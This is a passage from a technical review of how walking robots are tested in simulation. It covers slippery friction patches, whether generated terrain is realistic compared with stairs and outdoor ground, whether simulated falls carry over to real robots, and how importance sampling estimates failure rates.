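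A colour camera can help if the slippery surface looks different, though clear water on a tile could still be hard to recognise. *Spectral Signature Mapping from RGB Imagery for Terrain-Aware Navigation* (2025) describes a method that predicts friction from camera images. In one test, a real Go1 walked from rubber onto a whiteboard covered in cooking oil and back onto rubber. It slipped and failed when its controller used a small, fixed friction value, but stayed stable with the predicted values. To test such a robot in simulation, the generator would also have to control what each patch looks like.

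### Friction measured on real surfaces

Lin and colleagues also tested their friction estimates on a real Go1. The robot presses a front foot down with about 15 N and rubs it backwards, and a neural network estimates the coefficient from joint movements and torques. The researchers measured the test materials separately and found coefficients from 0.17 to 1.03, a range they describe as common in everyday life. The estimates ranked the materials correctly and were particularly accurate on slippery ones, but they were too high on high-grip surfaces. Lin and colleagues suspect that the real motors have more internal resistance than the simulated ones.

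A robot can stand on a slope of up to 9.6 degrees when the friction coefficient is 0.17, and up to about 46 degrees when it is 1.03. Rudin and colleagues trained with coefficients from 0.5 to 1.25, which leaves out the lower part of the range Lin and colleagues measured. A search limited to such a range would miss the most slippery everyday surfaces.

Other experiments on real robots compare controllers on slippery surfaces. Jenelten and colleagues had ANYmal trot in place while turning on a wet whiteboard. Over five attempts each, it stayed up for an average of 69.8 seconds with slip detection and 24.1 seconds without. The robot also walked on ice outdoors. The researchers don't give a friction coefficient for either surface, so nobody can reproduce the tests accurately in simulation.

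Varying friction in training seems to help, though the evidence is thin. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026), a robot trained with a fixed friction coefficient of 1.0 fell in three of ten attempts to walk forward on a wet vinyl sheet, while one trained with coefficients from 0.6 to 1.0 fell in none of ten. If the two controllers were equally good, all three falls would happen to the same controller about 21% of the time.

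Randomly varying the physics during training doesn't always prepare a controller for slippery ground. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) describes a controller trained this way that failed all five attempts on an oiled plastic sheet. The researchers then used about 30 minutes of data from the real robot to correct a learned model of its movements, and continued training the controller in that model. The retrained controller succeeded in all five of its attempts.

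### Why floor ratings don't transfer

Building standards also rate how slippery floors are for people. Some tests drag a rubber slider across the floor or swing one over it on a pendulum. Others have a person walk on a ramp that gets steeper until they slip. A shoe that starts to slip at 10 degrees has a coefficient of friction of roughly 0.18 on that floor, close to the lowest value measured by Lin and colleagues, but a robot wouldn't necessarily slip equally easily on the two surfaces.

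Friction depends on both surfaces in contact. A shoe has a broad sole, often with a tread that lets water escape, while many quadruped robots have small rubber balls for feet. The rubber, the pressure and the film of water underfoot can all differ, so a floor that is safe for shoes may be slippery for a robot, or the reverse.

The friction of a robot's foot can also be hard to describe with a single coefficient. *Walking on Roofs* (2026) used a robot arm to press a Go2 foot against a roof tile and drag it 10 cm. It measured friction while the foot was sliding, because the soft, hollow rubber kept deforming before the foot slipped, so the force needed to start a slide couldn't be measured reliably. A tester who wants realistic patches should make the same kind of measurement with the robot's own foot on the floors where the robot will work, both wet and dry.

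### The missing experiment

None of the closest studies searches for slippery patches that make a robot fall. Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues search terrain against a fixed controller but leave friction to future work. Shi and colleagues found that a learned attacker could steer a simulated quadruped to the edge of a staircase before making it fall, but the attacker couldn't change the ground. *QuadVerse* (2026) describes a search over friction, with one coefficient for each slippery region, to make the simulated robot move like the real one. The same kind of search could look for falls instead.

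arXiv, where most of this research appears, seems to have no study that optimises friction patches against a fixed walking controller. One may exist in a journal or inside a company.

The experiment would be fairly simple. A tester could start with a frozen controller on a level floor, so that height differences can't cause falls, and let the search place four patches with friction coefficients between 0.17 and 0.6. The walking commands should include braking and turning. The tester could run each map 20 times, as in the Cassie search, and sort the results in an archive by which foot slipped first and what the robot was doing at the time.

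Two comparisons would make the results informative. The first is with an equal number of random maps filed in the same archive, which the Cassie study lacked. The second is a rerun of each failure with the whole floor set to the friction coefficient of its slipperiest patch. If the robot crosses the uniform floor but falls on the patches, the sudden change in friction is the likely cause. A reference controller with the same sensors, trained on friction maps, could then show which maps are passable.

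The search could next include slopes and steps, since a patch that is harmless on level ground may be dangerous at the top of a staircase. Failures found on level floors would be easy to test on a real robot, because laying out a plastic sheet and some oil takes less work than building a hill of overlapping bumps.

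## Does generated terrain resemble real floors, stairs and outdoor ground?

Most generated terrain resembles real ground in some ways and not in others, and the people who build generators rarely measure the resemblance. "Realistic" can mean three different things, and each needs its own test:

- the shape could exist where the robot will work;
- it occurs there often enough to matter;
- it has the right surroundings, so the ground is laid out as it is in real places.

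Stairs with 17 cm steps are common, but steps that form rings around the robot, as in the benchmark by Gilewicz and colleagues, resemble a small amphitheatre rather than a stairwell. For finding faults, it is mostly enough that the shapes could exist. Estimating how often a robot will fall also requires the shapes to be as frequent as they are in real places and laid out in the same way.

### Stairs

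Stairs are the easiest to check because building codes set numerical limits on their dimensions. US states base their rules on the International Building Code, whose 2024 edition requires steps in most buildings to be 10.2 to 17.8 cm high, with treads at least 27.9 cm deep. England's official guidance, Approved Document K, has separate limits for private homes.

Terrain generators use very different ranges of stair height. *PGTT* (Ntagkas, Kiourt and Chatzilygeroudis, 2025) trained a perceptive controller for the Go2 on low stairs. *RPL* (Zhang, Seo and colleagues, 2026) trained one for Unitree's G1 humanoid on much higher stairs, then tested it on real stairs.

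| Stairs | Riser | Tread |
|---|---|---|
| US code, most buildings | 10.2 to 17.8 cm | at least 27.9 cm |
| US code, homes | up to 19.7 cm | at least 25.4 cm |
| English guidance, private homes | 15 to 22 cm | 22 to 30 cm |
| Quadruped benchmark, upward steps (times size factor) | up to 5 cm | 15 to 60 cm |
| Go2 training | 1 to 13 cm | 30 to 45 cm |
| Humanoid training | 5 to 27 cm | 25 to 30 cm |
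| Humanoid test on real stairs | 20 cm | 22, 25 and 30 cm |

At full difficulty, the tallest upward steps in the quadruped benchmark are at least as high as the lowest stair riser allowed in most US buildings only if the robot's size factor is at least 2. The main results use a quarter of full difficulty, where the size factor would have to be more than 8.

Ntagkas and colleagues tested their controller in simulation on obstacles 2 to 9 cm high, all lower than the minimum riser in most US buildings. Their robot could manage up to 12 cm but was most stable at 7 to 9 cm. High success on these obstacles is weak evidence of how the controller would perform on an ordinary staircase with 17 cm risers.

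The humanoid's training range covers all the legal risers in the table and goes beyond them. If a program drew risers and treads evenly and independently from that range, only about one staircase in seven would meet the US limits for most buildings. That mix is fine for training, because practice on harder stairs can help with ordinary ones, but a success rate averaged over it wouldn't predict the success rate in an office building.

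The real test stairs were also demanding. They had 20 cm risers and 22 cm treads, so their pitch was 42.3 degrees, slightly above the 42-degree maximum in English guidance for private homes. The robot's foot is 21 cm long, so it had only 1 cm to spare on each tread. In most US buildings it would have at least 6.9 cm.

Ranges of riser height and tread depth also leave out small differences between steps. The US code lets the highest and lowest riser in one flight differ by up to 9.5 mm, while the benchmark's formula makes every step in a staircase equally high. A blind controller that has adapted to the first ten steps could catch a foot on a slightly higher eleventh. The code also lets a flight climb 3.66 m between landings, enough for 20 steps of 17.8 cm, whereas the benchmark cuts off all terrain at 30 cm times the size factor. On a long flight, a robot that drifts slightly to one side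 with each step might reach the edge of the stairs only near the top.

Building codes don't show how common each stair size is, and many older stairs don't meet current codes. Getting the frequencies right requires measuring the stairs in the buildings where the robot will work.

### Layout rules for stairs

Ntagkas and colleagues also try to get the layout right. They build terrain from tiles that represent straight stair segments, corners and flat floor, using an algorithm called Wave Function Collapse. The algorithm fills a grid so that neighbouring tiles always fit together:

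1. Start with a grid in which every cell could still hold any tile.
2. Pick a cell and fix its tile.
3. Rule out every tile that no longer fits in the neighbouring cells, then in their neighbours, and so on.
4. Repeat until every cell has one tile.

The grid is 5 by 5 tiles, and the robot starts in the centre. Each stair segment has two to four steps, and the cell at the top of it can hold a floor tile or another stair segment that starts at that height.

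These rules produce corners and landings that a single formula for ring-shaped stairs can't. But they only ensure that neighbouring tiles fit, so a staircase may lead nowhere. The generator also has no training data, so the frequency of each layout isn't based on real buildings. A tester could count how often each pair of neighbouring tiles occurs in real floor plans and choose tiles accordingly.

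Ntagkas and colleagues say that building terrain from whole stair segments encourages structural realism, but they don't compare the layouts with real buildings. Their experiments also can't show whether the layouts helped, because all the controllers they compared trained on the same kind of terrain.

### Thresholds, gaps and cables

Accessible indoor floors are much gentler than most generated terrain. US accessibility standards limit new door thresholds to 1.3 cm high and ramps to a slope of 1 in 12, or 4.8 degrees. The quadruped benchmark has slopes of up to 20 degrees, and the humanoid trained on slopes of up to 37 degrees.

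Narrow gaps also exist indoors. The same standards allow a gap of up to 3.2 cm between a lift and the landing, but a robot crosses only one such gap before it is back on flat floor. The benchmark's rings of trenches, which may explain much of its ranking of training methods, are unlike anything in an ordinary building.

Cables are common on floors but hard to represent in a heightfield. Suppose a straight cable 8 mm thick runs parallel to the lines of a heightfield with points 5 cm apart. It has an 84% chance of lying between two lines of points and disappearing from the terrain. Otherwise, it becomes a ridge 8 mm high and 10 cm wide. A cable in a heightfield also can't roll under a foot or loop around a leg, so a useful test of cables needs a separate, movable object in the simulation.

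### Roughness at different scales

No code sets limits for outdoor ground, so a comparison has to rely on measurements. One useful measure is the typical height difference *s* between two points a distance *L* apart. On a fractal surface, it follows the rule

*s*(*L*) = *s*(*L*₀) · (*L* / *L*₀)^*H*

where *L*₀ is a reference distance and the exponent *H* lies between 0 and 1. If *H* is 1, the ground is equally steep at every scale. If *H* is 0.5, height differences shrink by a factor of 10 when the distance shrinks by a factor of 100, so the ground is ten times steeper at the smaller scale. Natural surfaces often follow such a rule over a limited range, but *H* varies from place to place and can change at a particular scale, such as the size of the local stones.

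Many generators leave out the smallest terrain features, such as a 4 cm stone under one side of a foot. The Cassie search uses broad bumps and the quadruped benchmark uses smooth noise, so both test balance only on wide unevenness.

Flat ground with scattered sharp stones can have the same typical height differences, *s*(*L*), as gently rolling ground. A comparison for legged robots should therefore also include the distribution of slopes and the largest height difference within the length of a foot.

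### Mountains shrunk to the size of a robot

An early attempt to learn terrain from real data relies on the fractal idea. Zhang and Yang (2022), in *Generating a Terrain-Robustness Benchmark for Legged Locomotion*, wanted a common set of test terrains for finished controllers. They chose US elevation maps with a lot of relief and cut them into patches of 225 by 225 points. The points are about 30 m apart, so each patch is 6.75 km wide. They then treated the points as 2.5 cm apart, which shrinks each patch by a factor of 1,200 to a width of 5.6 m, and set the maximum height to 25 cm.

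When a patch of terrain with 300 m between its lowest and highest points is scaled down to 5.6 m wide, the remaining height difference depends heavily on *H*. With *H* = 1, height shrinks by the same factor as width, which leaves a difference of 25 cm. With *H* = 0.5, height shrinks by a factor of only about 35, which leaves 8.7 m. Maps with one point every 30 m contain no information about the value of *H* at the scale of a robot's foot.

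Landscape maps shrunk to a robot's scale may not resemble the ground it walks on, because rivers and landslides shape valleys, while stones, roots and tufts of grass shape the ground under a foot. The shrunken maps may match bare, eroded soil well, since small channels there can look like miniature valleys. They are less likely to resemble a forest floor or rubble.

Zhang and Yang trained a conditional generative adversarial network (GAN) on the patches. A GAN consists of two neural networks. Here, the generator turns a set of control points that mark peaks and pits into a full terrain, and the discriminator learns to distinguish these terrains from real patches with the same kind of control points. Training the two networks against each other makes the generated terrain look more like the original maps, but the training examples include no real ground at a scale of centimetres.

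The generator's output had occasional spikes, so the researchers smoothed it. The smoothing also makes real edges less steep. A 5 cm ledge, which the grid represents as a 63-degree ramp between two neighbouring points, becomes a ramp of about 39 degrees.

A third network, the sampler, learns to place up to 60 control points so that the terrain gets a chosen difficulty score:

*β* = 0.3 · (spread of slopes) + 0.5 · (average slope)² + 0.2 · (average deviation from mean height)

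The formula expresses slopes as fractions of 90 degrees and the height deviation as a fraction of the maximum height. For example, if the slopes average 18 degrees with a standard deviation of 9 degrees, and heights deviate from the mean by 3.75 cm on average, the score is 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.08.

Terrains built from random control points typically scored between 0.02 and 0.05, while those from the trained sampler reached 0.08. The sampler is a generative flow network, which draws each terrain with a probability proportional to its reward. This keeps the terrains varied, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning tends to produce only a few high-scoring ones. For the hard set, the reward is set so that each extra 0.01 in score makes a terrain about 30 times as likely to be drawn.

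The score depends only on the surface, and no robot walks on the terrain while the sampler learns. The sampler therefore does not search for one controller's faults, and a terrain with a high score may be easy for a particular robot.

The evidence that the generated terrain is realistic is a set of photographs of real ground, paired with generated terrains that look similar. The researchers describe the photos as cherry-picked. The pairs suggest that some of the generated shapes could exist in the real world, but they can't show how common those shapes are.

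### Blending real hillsides

Yu, Xu and Liu (2024), in *Adaptive Diffusion Terrain Generator for Autonomous Uneven Terrain Navigation*, used much finer elevation data, with points 10 cm apart. Their generator produces training terrain, mainly for two wheeled robots, Jackal and Husky. It is a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to remove noise from real examples until it can turn noise into new ones. To create a new terrain, the program

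1. takes several existing terrains and adds noise to them;
2. averages the noisy versions, giving more weight to terrains on which the robot's success rate is close to a target;
3. uses the diffusion model to remove the noise.

A little noise produces terrain close to the originals, and more noise produces more unusual shapes. The model learned from 3,000 real tiles, each 12.8 m wide, so its output should stay close to natural shapes. But all the tiles come from one area of southern California about 600 m across. The area's published coordinates suggest it has room for only about 2,300 tiles without overlap, so some of the training tiles probably overlap. The tiles include no forests, river banks or city streets.

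Yu and colleagues tested the trained controllers in simulation on 30 real terrains from a site in Idaho. The table shows how often each wheeled robot reached its goal.

| Training terrain | Jackal | Husky |
|---|---|---|
| Blended by the diffusion model | 87% | 85% |
| Real tiles, selected by difficulty | 67% | 69% |
| Hand-designed formulas, adjusted by difficulty | 43% | 68% |

Training on real tiles alone produced worse controllers than training on blends of real tiles, even though the test terrain was also real, probably because the fixed collection ran out of tiles at the right difficulty. Real tiles were clearly better than terrain generated from formulas for Jackal, but made almost no difference for Husky, which copes better with uneven ground. Realistic shapes can therefore help in training, but the terrain still needs to be at the right difficulty.

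The researchers also trained controllers for the Go1 robot and tested them on a 1.2 km outdoor loop. The robot rolled over twice with the controller trained on blended terrain, 11 times with the one trained on formula-generated terrain, and six times with the manufacturer's controller. This supports using the generator to train legged robots, though one loop is a small sample.

None of these results measures how closely the terrain resembles real ground. A blend of two real hillsides may not match any hillside that exists, and points 10 cm apart are too widely spaced to capture most stones that would fit under Go1's foot.

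### Terrain from a sentence or a photo

*GenTe* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2025) generates terrain from a photo or a written description, such as a park with stairs on the left and fitness equipment nearby. It uses an existing language model, or a vision-language model for photos, instead of training one on terrain. The model chooses functions from a library that includes slopes, stairs, rocks, pillars, water and soft ground, and sets their parameters.

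This approach addresses layout directly because a photo shows how objects are arranged, but it is less reliable for size. It is often unclear from a single photo whether a step is 12 or 18 cm high, so the model has to estimate the height, and that difference can determine whether a small robot gets up the stairs.

Wan and colleagues trained a two-legged robot on the basic terrain types and used the generated terrains only for testing. They published 100 generated terrains, half generated from text and half from images. People reviewed the terrains for quality and accuracy, but the paper reports no review scores. All the experiments took place in simulation.

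Water and soft ground are useful additions, but added physics needs checking too. *GenTe* computes the drag on a leg in water from

*F* = ½ · *C* · *ρ* · *A* · *v*²

where *C* is the drag coefficient, *ρ* the density of the water, *A* the area facing the flow and *v* the speed. For a cylindrical leg, *A* should be the diameter times the submerged length. The paper uses the circumference instead, which makes the drag about three times too large. For a leg 10 cm thick and 20 cm deep in water, moving at 1 m/s with *C* = 1, the correct force is about 10 N and the paper's formula gives 32 N. A person looking at a picture of the scene couldn't notice this.

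### Standard test terrains

Physical test terrains offer a compromise between realistic ground and free invention. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed a set for response robots, which search damaged buildings or inspect suspected bombs. ASTM International, a standards organisation, published test methods that use them. They include

- stepfields, which are uneven surfaces of square wooden posts cut to different lengths;
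- short ramps that tilt in alternating directions;
- gaps, hurdles, inclined planes and stairs.

A stepfield reproduces some of the difficulty of rubble, such as sudden height changes and small footholds, though it doesn't look like a collapsed building. Another laboratory can build the same stepfield from its plan. Real rubble shifts after each run, so two robots never face quite the same test on it.

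On repeatable terrain, testers can run a controller enough times to measure its reliability. A controller that fails 10% of the time has a 35% chance of completing 10 runs without a failure, but only a 4% chance of completing 30. A short demonstration on realistic ground is therefore weaker evidence of reliability than a long series on a wooden stepfield.

The same stepfield can be harder or easier depending on the robot's feet. If the posts are 10 cm across, a small round foot fits on a single post. The humanoid's 21 cm foot has to rest on several, often at different heights. Results for one type of robot therefore don't apply to another.

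Stepfields could also limit a search to terrain that people can build. A square 1.2 m wide holds 144 posts of this size, and the generator could choose one of five lengths for each post. Someone could then build any terrain that makes the simulated robot fall, without approximating a smooth generated surface in wood. Standard stepfields have fixed patterns, so the generated ones would not be standard tests, but other laboratories could still copy them.

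### Should a test exclude unrealistic terrain?

Testers can miss real faults if they reject terrain for being unrealistic. Cassie drifted to one side on smooth mathematical platforms that nobody would build, but it might also drift on a loading ramp or a raised path of the same width.

A filter that keeps only typical terrain can remove the cases a test should find. Suppose one flight of stairs in 500 has a broken step, and a filter discards the least typical 1% of flights. The test will probably then include no broken steps, although a delivery robot that climbs 50 flights a day would meet one about every ten days. Even without a filter, generators trained on real examples can leave out rare damage because their training data contains few or no examples of it.

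One study's training method offers some support for testing on impassable terrain. In *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding*, Zhang, Klemm and colleagues (2026) trained a network to reconstruct the ground from depth images. They deliberately included many terrains their robots couldn't cross, to help the network cope with unfamiliar places. But the network only has to estimate the shape of the ground, so this doesn't show that a walking controller should be tested on such terrain.

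The main argument for realistic terrain is that engineers have limited time, and a search can produce hundreds of failures on ground the robot will never meet. Fixing those failures can also make ordinary walking worse, as happened when Cassie got extra training on hard random terrain.

Judging realism after the search is usually better than filtering during it, because engineers never see the terrains that a filter removes. The quality-diversity archive from the Cassie study could include an extra descriptor that measures how much each terrain differs from the nearest scanned ground. The search would then keep failures on both ordinary and strange terrain, and engineers could start with those on ordinary terrain.

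### Measuring whether a failure matters

For a particular failure, a tester can find out which part of the terrain causes it and whether that part exists in real places:

1. Remove one feature at a time and rerun the controller, until only the features needed for the failure remain.
2. Change the remaining terrain gradually into the most similar piece of scanned ground, and measure the fall rate at each stage.
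3. Count how often similar ground occurs at the sites where the robot will work.

In the second step, the tester can mix the two surfaces with

*h*(*t*) = (1 − *t*) · *h*found + *t* · *h*scanned

and raise *t* from 0 to 1. If the robot still falls often at *t* = 1, the fault occurs on ground that exists. If the falls stop at *t* = 0.1, the fault may depend on a detail that only the generator produces.

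The count then shows how urgent the fault is. Suppose the robot falls 40% of the time on a certain kind of kerb, and 3 of 600 scanned kerbs are of that kind. A robot that crosses 200 kerbs a day would, on average, cross one of these a day and fall 0.4 times. Such kerbs may still cause falls even if a survey finds none. If 1% of all kerbs were of this kind, a random sample of 300 would miss them about 5% of the time, but the robot would cross about two a day.

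To evaluate a whole generator, a tester can run several controllers on its terrain and on scans of real places, in the same simulator, and compare the results. If the controllers rank differently on the two, the generator is a poor substitute for those places, even if its terrain looks realistic. For example, Eurekaverse's lead disappeared on the scanned debris site.

A tester can evaluate a realism filter by running two searches with the same computing budget, one with the filter and one without, and then trying to reproduce the failures from both on scanned ground. The filter is too strict if the filtered search misses reproducible failures that the unfiltered search finds. It is worth keeping if the filtered search finds more reproducible failures overall and misses none of the serious ones. The scans have to include damaged and unusual places, or the comparison would leave out the same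 rare cases as the filter.

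## What does a fall in simulation say about the real robot?

A simulated robot can fall on an accurate scan of a real kerb because its controller is faulty, or because the simulator miscalculated the contact between foot and kerb. If the simulator was wrong, the real robot may cross the kerb without trouble. If the fall would also happen to the real robot, the tester still has to work out how often it would happen in use.

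### Errors a search can exploit

Suppose a simulator causes a false fall on one terrain in 1,000. A test on 1,000 random terrains would include about one such terrain. The Cassie search tested 200,000 terrains, so it would include about 200. The search keeps the terrains that are hardest for the robot, so many of those 200 could be among the 930 in its archive.

Contact is a likely source of such errors. A simulator advances time in small steps, which last 5 milliseconds in the search by Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues. A foot moving at 2 m/s travels 1 cm in that time, so it can be up to 1 cm inside the ground before the program detects the contact. The program then pushes the foot out, and a deep overlap can produce a much larger force than a real foot would experience. Many physics engines predict contacts to reduce this problem, but thin or sharp shapes can still cause errors.

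Heightfields also introduce errors in the direction of contact forces at edges. On a grid with points 5 cm apart, a 5 cm step becomes a 45-degree ramp. A 100 N force perpendicular to the top of the step points straight up, but the same force perpendicular to the ramp pushes the foot sideways with 71 N. Moving the foot a few millimetres can change which of the two surfaces the simulator uses. A real rubber foot bends around the edge, so the force changes more gradually.

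The Cassie search could favour these errors. Two of its five penalties are for high contact forces and for stumbles against vertical surfaces, so a false spike in force directly raises a terrain's score. Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues don't report how many of the failures they found depended on contact errors.

Other simplifications can hide falls that the real robot would have. For example, rigid simulated ground never gives way under a foot as soft soil does, unless the program adds extra forces, as Wan and colleagues do.

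An inaccurate motor model can hide real falls or produce false ones. A real motor usually delivers less torque at high speed, and its response lags slightly behind the command. If the simulator leaves this out, the simulated robot may catch itself with a quick step that the real robot can't make. If the simulated motors are too weak, the search will report falls that the real robot would avoid. Shi and colleagues found attacks in simulation that pushed a knee motor of ANYmal past its torque limit when a single foot landed with the leg in an awkward position. The real robot's response at that moment depends on motor details that a simple model leaves out.

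### Repeating the fall in simulation

The weakest check is to rerun the simulation on the same terrain with slightly different starting postures. This rules out falls that happened by chance, but not falls caused by simulator errors, because an error at a fixed edge can recur in every run. The Cassie search subtracts points for results that vary, so it may score a consistent simulator error higher than a real fault that appears only occasionally.

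A tester can rerun the trials with a smaller time step or a finer terrain grid. Halving the time step halves how far a foot can sink into the ground before the simulator detects contact, and a finer grid changes the shape of the terrain's edges. If the falls stop after either change, the original result probably depended on a numerical detail. But a finer grid also makes steps steeper, so falls that occur only on the finer grid may be more realistic than the earlier successes.

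Replaying the terrain in a different simulator is a stronger check, because the second simulator computes contacts differently. *Perceptive Behavior Foundation Model* reports such a comparison for a humanoid on slopes, boxes and stairs. The same controller, on the same types of terrain, completed 94.0% of attempts in Isaac Lab and 89.1% in MuJoCo, another widely used simulator. The failure rate was therefore about four fifths higher in MuJoCo. The reported uncertainty in the overall completion rates is up to 4.5 percentage points, so the true difference could be much smaller.

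People had chosen that humanoid's test terrain in advance. When a search finds the terrain, the second simulator should often produce fewer falls than the first, because the search selected terrain that caused falls in the first. Since some decline is expected, a tester should look at individual terrains. If the robot falls on a terrain in 18 of 20 runs in one simulator and in none of 20 in the other, at least one simulator is inaccurate on that terrain.

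Two simulators can also agree and both be wrong, because the replay can't reveal errors in assumptions they share, such as rigid ground or the same motor model. Tests on scans of real places, like those in *FCTS*, remove much of the doubt about the shape of the ground, but not the doubts about contact and motors.

### Building the terrain

The strongest check is to build the terrain and run the real robot on it. No published study seems to have done this with terrain found by a search and counted the falls. *Perceptive Behavior Foundation Model* demonstrated 35 kinds of motion on a real humanoid, including on steps and boxes, but ran no repeated trials, so there is no real-world success rate to compare with the 94.0% in simulation.

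The closest evidence comes from Shi and colleagues, who tested attacks on a real ANYmal with a perceptive controller that had already run in the DARPA underground competition. In simulation, they trained a second neural network to make the robot fall by altering the controller's walking command by up to 0.5 m/s or 0.5 radians per second, and its measurement of the body's orientation by up to 3 degrees. They also limited how quickly these values could change, because real measurement errors drift rather than jump.

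The attack used orientation errors of up to 3 degrees to topple the simulated robot, and the same limit destabilised the real one, which the researchers stopped before it hit the ground. Both robots stayed up when the errors were limited to 2 degrees. After extra training against attacks, the controller withstood newly trained attacks with errors of up to 5 degrees, both in simulation and on hardware. These matching results are better evidence that the simulator predicts real falls than a single matching fall would be, because a simulator that exaggerated every disturbance would probably have predicted a fall at 2 degrees.

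The size of the attack was also realistic, since motion-capture measurements showed that ANYmal's estimate of its own orientation could be wrong by almost 3 degrees on flat indoor ground.

This success may not carry over to terrain. The researchers could apply the altered inputs to the real robot exactly because they made the changes in software. They left pushes out of the hardware test because they couldn't reproduce them accurately, and a simulated terrain would also be hard to build accurately. For safety, they also tested only on flat ground, which has no edges that a simulator could model incorrectly.

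An experiment on physical terrain would need a comparison set. A tester could build five terrains on which the simulated robot usually falls and five of similar height on which it rarely does. If the real robot fell about equally often on both sets, the simulator would not have predicted which terrains make it fall, even if it fell often. An overhead rope could catch the robot without supporting it during normal walking.

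The builders would also have to scan the finished terrain and rerun the simulation on the scan. If a fault appears only on platforms of a particular width, a construction error of a centimetre or two could keep it from appearing.

### From test falls to a failure rate

In another experiment, Shi and colleagues pushed a simulated ANYmal, run by a blind controller, as it walked across flat ground. Four standard tests with constant, random or sudden pushes caused no falls in 1,000 trials. A trained attacker, limited to the same maximum force, made the robot fall every time. The failure rate depends on how the pushes are chosen, so neither the standard tests nor the attack measured how often the controller would fail in real use.

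Importance sampling corrects for this with its weights, and a short derivation shows why they work. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the robot meets terrain *x* at work, *q*(*x*) the probability that the test includes it, and *r*(*x*) the probability that the robot falls on it. The failure rate at work is

*P*fail = Σ *p*(*x*) · *r*(*x*)

Multiplying and dividing each term by *q*(*x*) changes nothing, as long as *q*(*x*) isn't zero:

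*P*fail = Σ *q*(*x*) · [ *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*) ] · *r*(*x*)

This is now an average over the terrain in the test, with each fall multiplied by the weight *w* = *p*/*q*. After *n* test runs, the estimate is

*P*fail ≈ (1/*n*) · Σ *w*(*x*i) · *c*i

where *c*i is 1 if run *i* ended in a fall and 0 if it didn't.

Suppose bad ground makes up 1% of the ground at a site but half of the test. The robot falls on half of the bad stretches and never anywhere else. A test with 1,000 runs gives these results:

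| Ground | Share at the site | Share of the test | Falls | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 1% | 50% | 250 | 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 |
| Ordinary | 99% | 50% | 0 | 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98 |

The raw fall rate is 250/1,000 = 25%. The weighted rate is 250 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.5%, which is correct because the robot falls on half of 1% of the ground.

The hard test also needs fewer runs for the same precision. In 1,000 runs on terrain sampled as often as it occurs at the site, the robot would fall only about five times, and the count could easily be two or nine by chance. It would take about 66,000 of these runs to match the precision of the weighted hard test.

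But the weights make the estimate sensitive to unexpected falls on ordinary ground, each of which counts 99 times as much as a fall on bad ground. One fall in the robot's 500 runs on ordinary ground would raise the estimate from 0.5% to about 0.7%.

### Finding a failure is easier than measuring the rate

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) gave an early demonstration with a simulated humanoid robot in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. They varied the robot's starting pose and kept the ground flat. The robot had to stay standing, and a run counted as a failure if its head dropped below 70 cm.

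The controller failed too rarely to provide enough failures to learn from, so the researchers trained a risk model, a neural network that predicts failures, on data from earlier, weaker versions of the controller. To find a failure, their program drew 10,000 random starting poses, ran the controller from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the robot fell.

Across five controllers, the search needed a median of 33 runs to find a failure, compared with 110,000 for random testing. The median speed-up was 3,100 times. Random testing would have needed more than 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of finding one failure, which is more than the controller's entire training. The advantage was smaller when measured in time. In the median case, random testing took 77 hours on average, while the search took 6 minutes plus 70 minutes to train the risk model.

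Estimating the failure rate was much harder than finding one failure, because a good estimate has to cover all the kinds of pose that can lead to a fall. The weighted method needed 15,000 runs to get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, and random testing needed 510,000, 34 times as many.

Uesato and colleagues also derived the best way to distribute the test runs. The test should include each case with a probability proportional to

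*p*(*x*) · √*r*(*x*)

Suppose two terrains are equally common at a site, and the robot falls 81% of the time on the first and 1% of the time on the second. The test should visit the first terrain nine times as often as the second, not 81 times. With more extreme proportions, falls on the second terrain would be so rare in the test, and carry such large weights, that the estimate would depend mostly on luck.

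The true risks are unknown, so the test relies on the risk model. If the model misses a kind of failure, a test of limited length will probably miss it too, and the estimated rate will be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest running ordinary random tests alongside the weighted ones, which at most doubles the amount of testing. With terrain, a new controller may also fail in different places from its earlier versions. A controller that has just learned to jump, for example, may fall on landings that earlier versions never attempted.

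### The Go2 terrain experiment

He et al. apply importance weighting to terrain, using a Go2 simulated in MuJoCo. At each step, their program places one of 10,000 possible bumps or hollows near the robot. They train its risk model on recorded runs, labeling the last four steps before a failure as dangerous and all other steps as safe. The model's output ranks the bumps and hollows by risk but isn't an accurate probability of failure.

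When at least one bump has a score above 0.3, the program normally chooses bumps with probabilities proportional to their scores, with a 1% chance of choosing evenly among all 10,000 instead. When no bump scores that high, it always chooses evenly. It records the probability of every choice, and the weight of a whole run is the product of the weights of its steps:

*W* = *w*₁ · *w*₂ · … · *w*T

The weight of a run is the product of the weights of its steps, so it can become very small or very large. If the program picks a bump with 50 times its normal probability, the weight for that step is 0.02, and two such steps reduce the weight of the run to 0.0004. A bump with a score near zero comes up a hundred times less often than it would if all bumps were equally likely, so its weight is 100. The researchers tested each controller with about 120,000 runs, so a single failure with a total weight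 of 100 would add 8.3 failures per 10,000 runs to the estimate, more than twice the estimated rate for the original controller.

A run here fails if the robot falls, gets stuck, hits something hard with its body or thigh, or doesn't reach the end of the terrain within 30 simulation steps.

He and colleagues used the risky terrain to train a specialist controller. The original controller runs until the risk score passes a threshold, and then the specialist takes over. For comparison, they trained another controller on randomly collected data. The table shows the weighted estimates.

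| Controller | Training rounds | Failures per 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 3.58 |
| Random data | 1 | 3.57 |
| Random data | 3 | 3.89 |
| Random data, with switching | 1 | 3.38 |
| Risky terrain, with switching | 3 | 2.48 |
| Risky terrain, with switching | 6 | 2.43 |
| Risky terrain, with earlier switching | 6 | 1.47 |

The final system has a 59% lower failure rate than the original controller. Almost half of the reduction came from lowering the threshold after training on risky terrain, so that the specialist took over sooner. The researchers chose the new threshold using separate validation runs.

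The comparison with random data is also uneven. The specialist had six rounds of training and the other controller had three. After three rounds each, the rates were 2.48 for the specialist and 3.89 for the other controller, but only the specialist's figure includes switching. The two also differed in training settings and in the amount of accumulated data. He et al. acknowledge these differences, and their results are stronger evidence for the whole procedure than for the choice of terrain alone.

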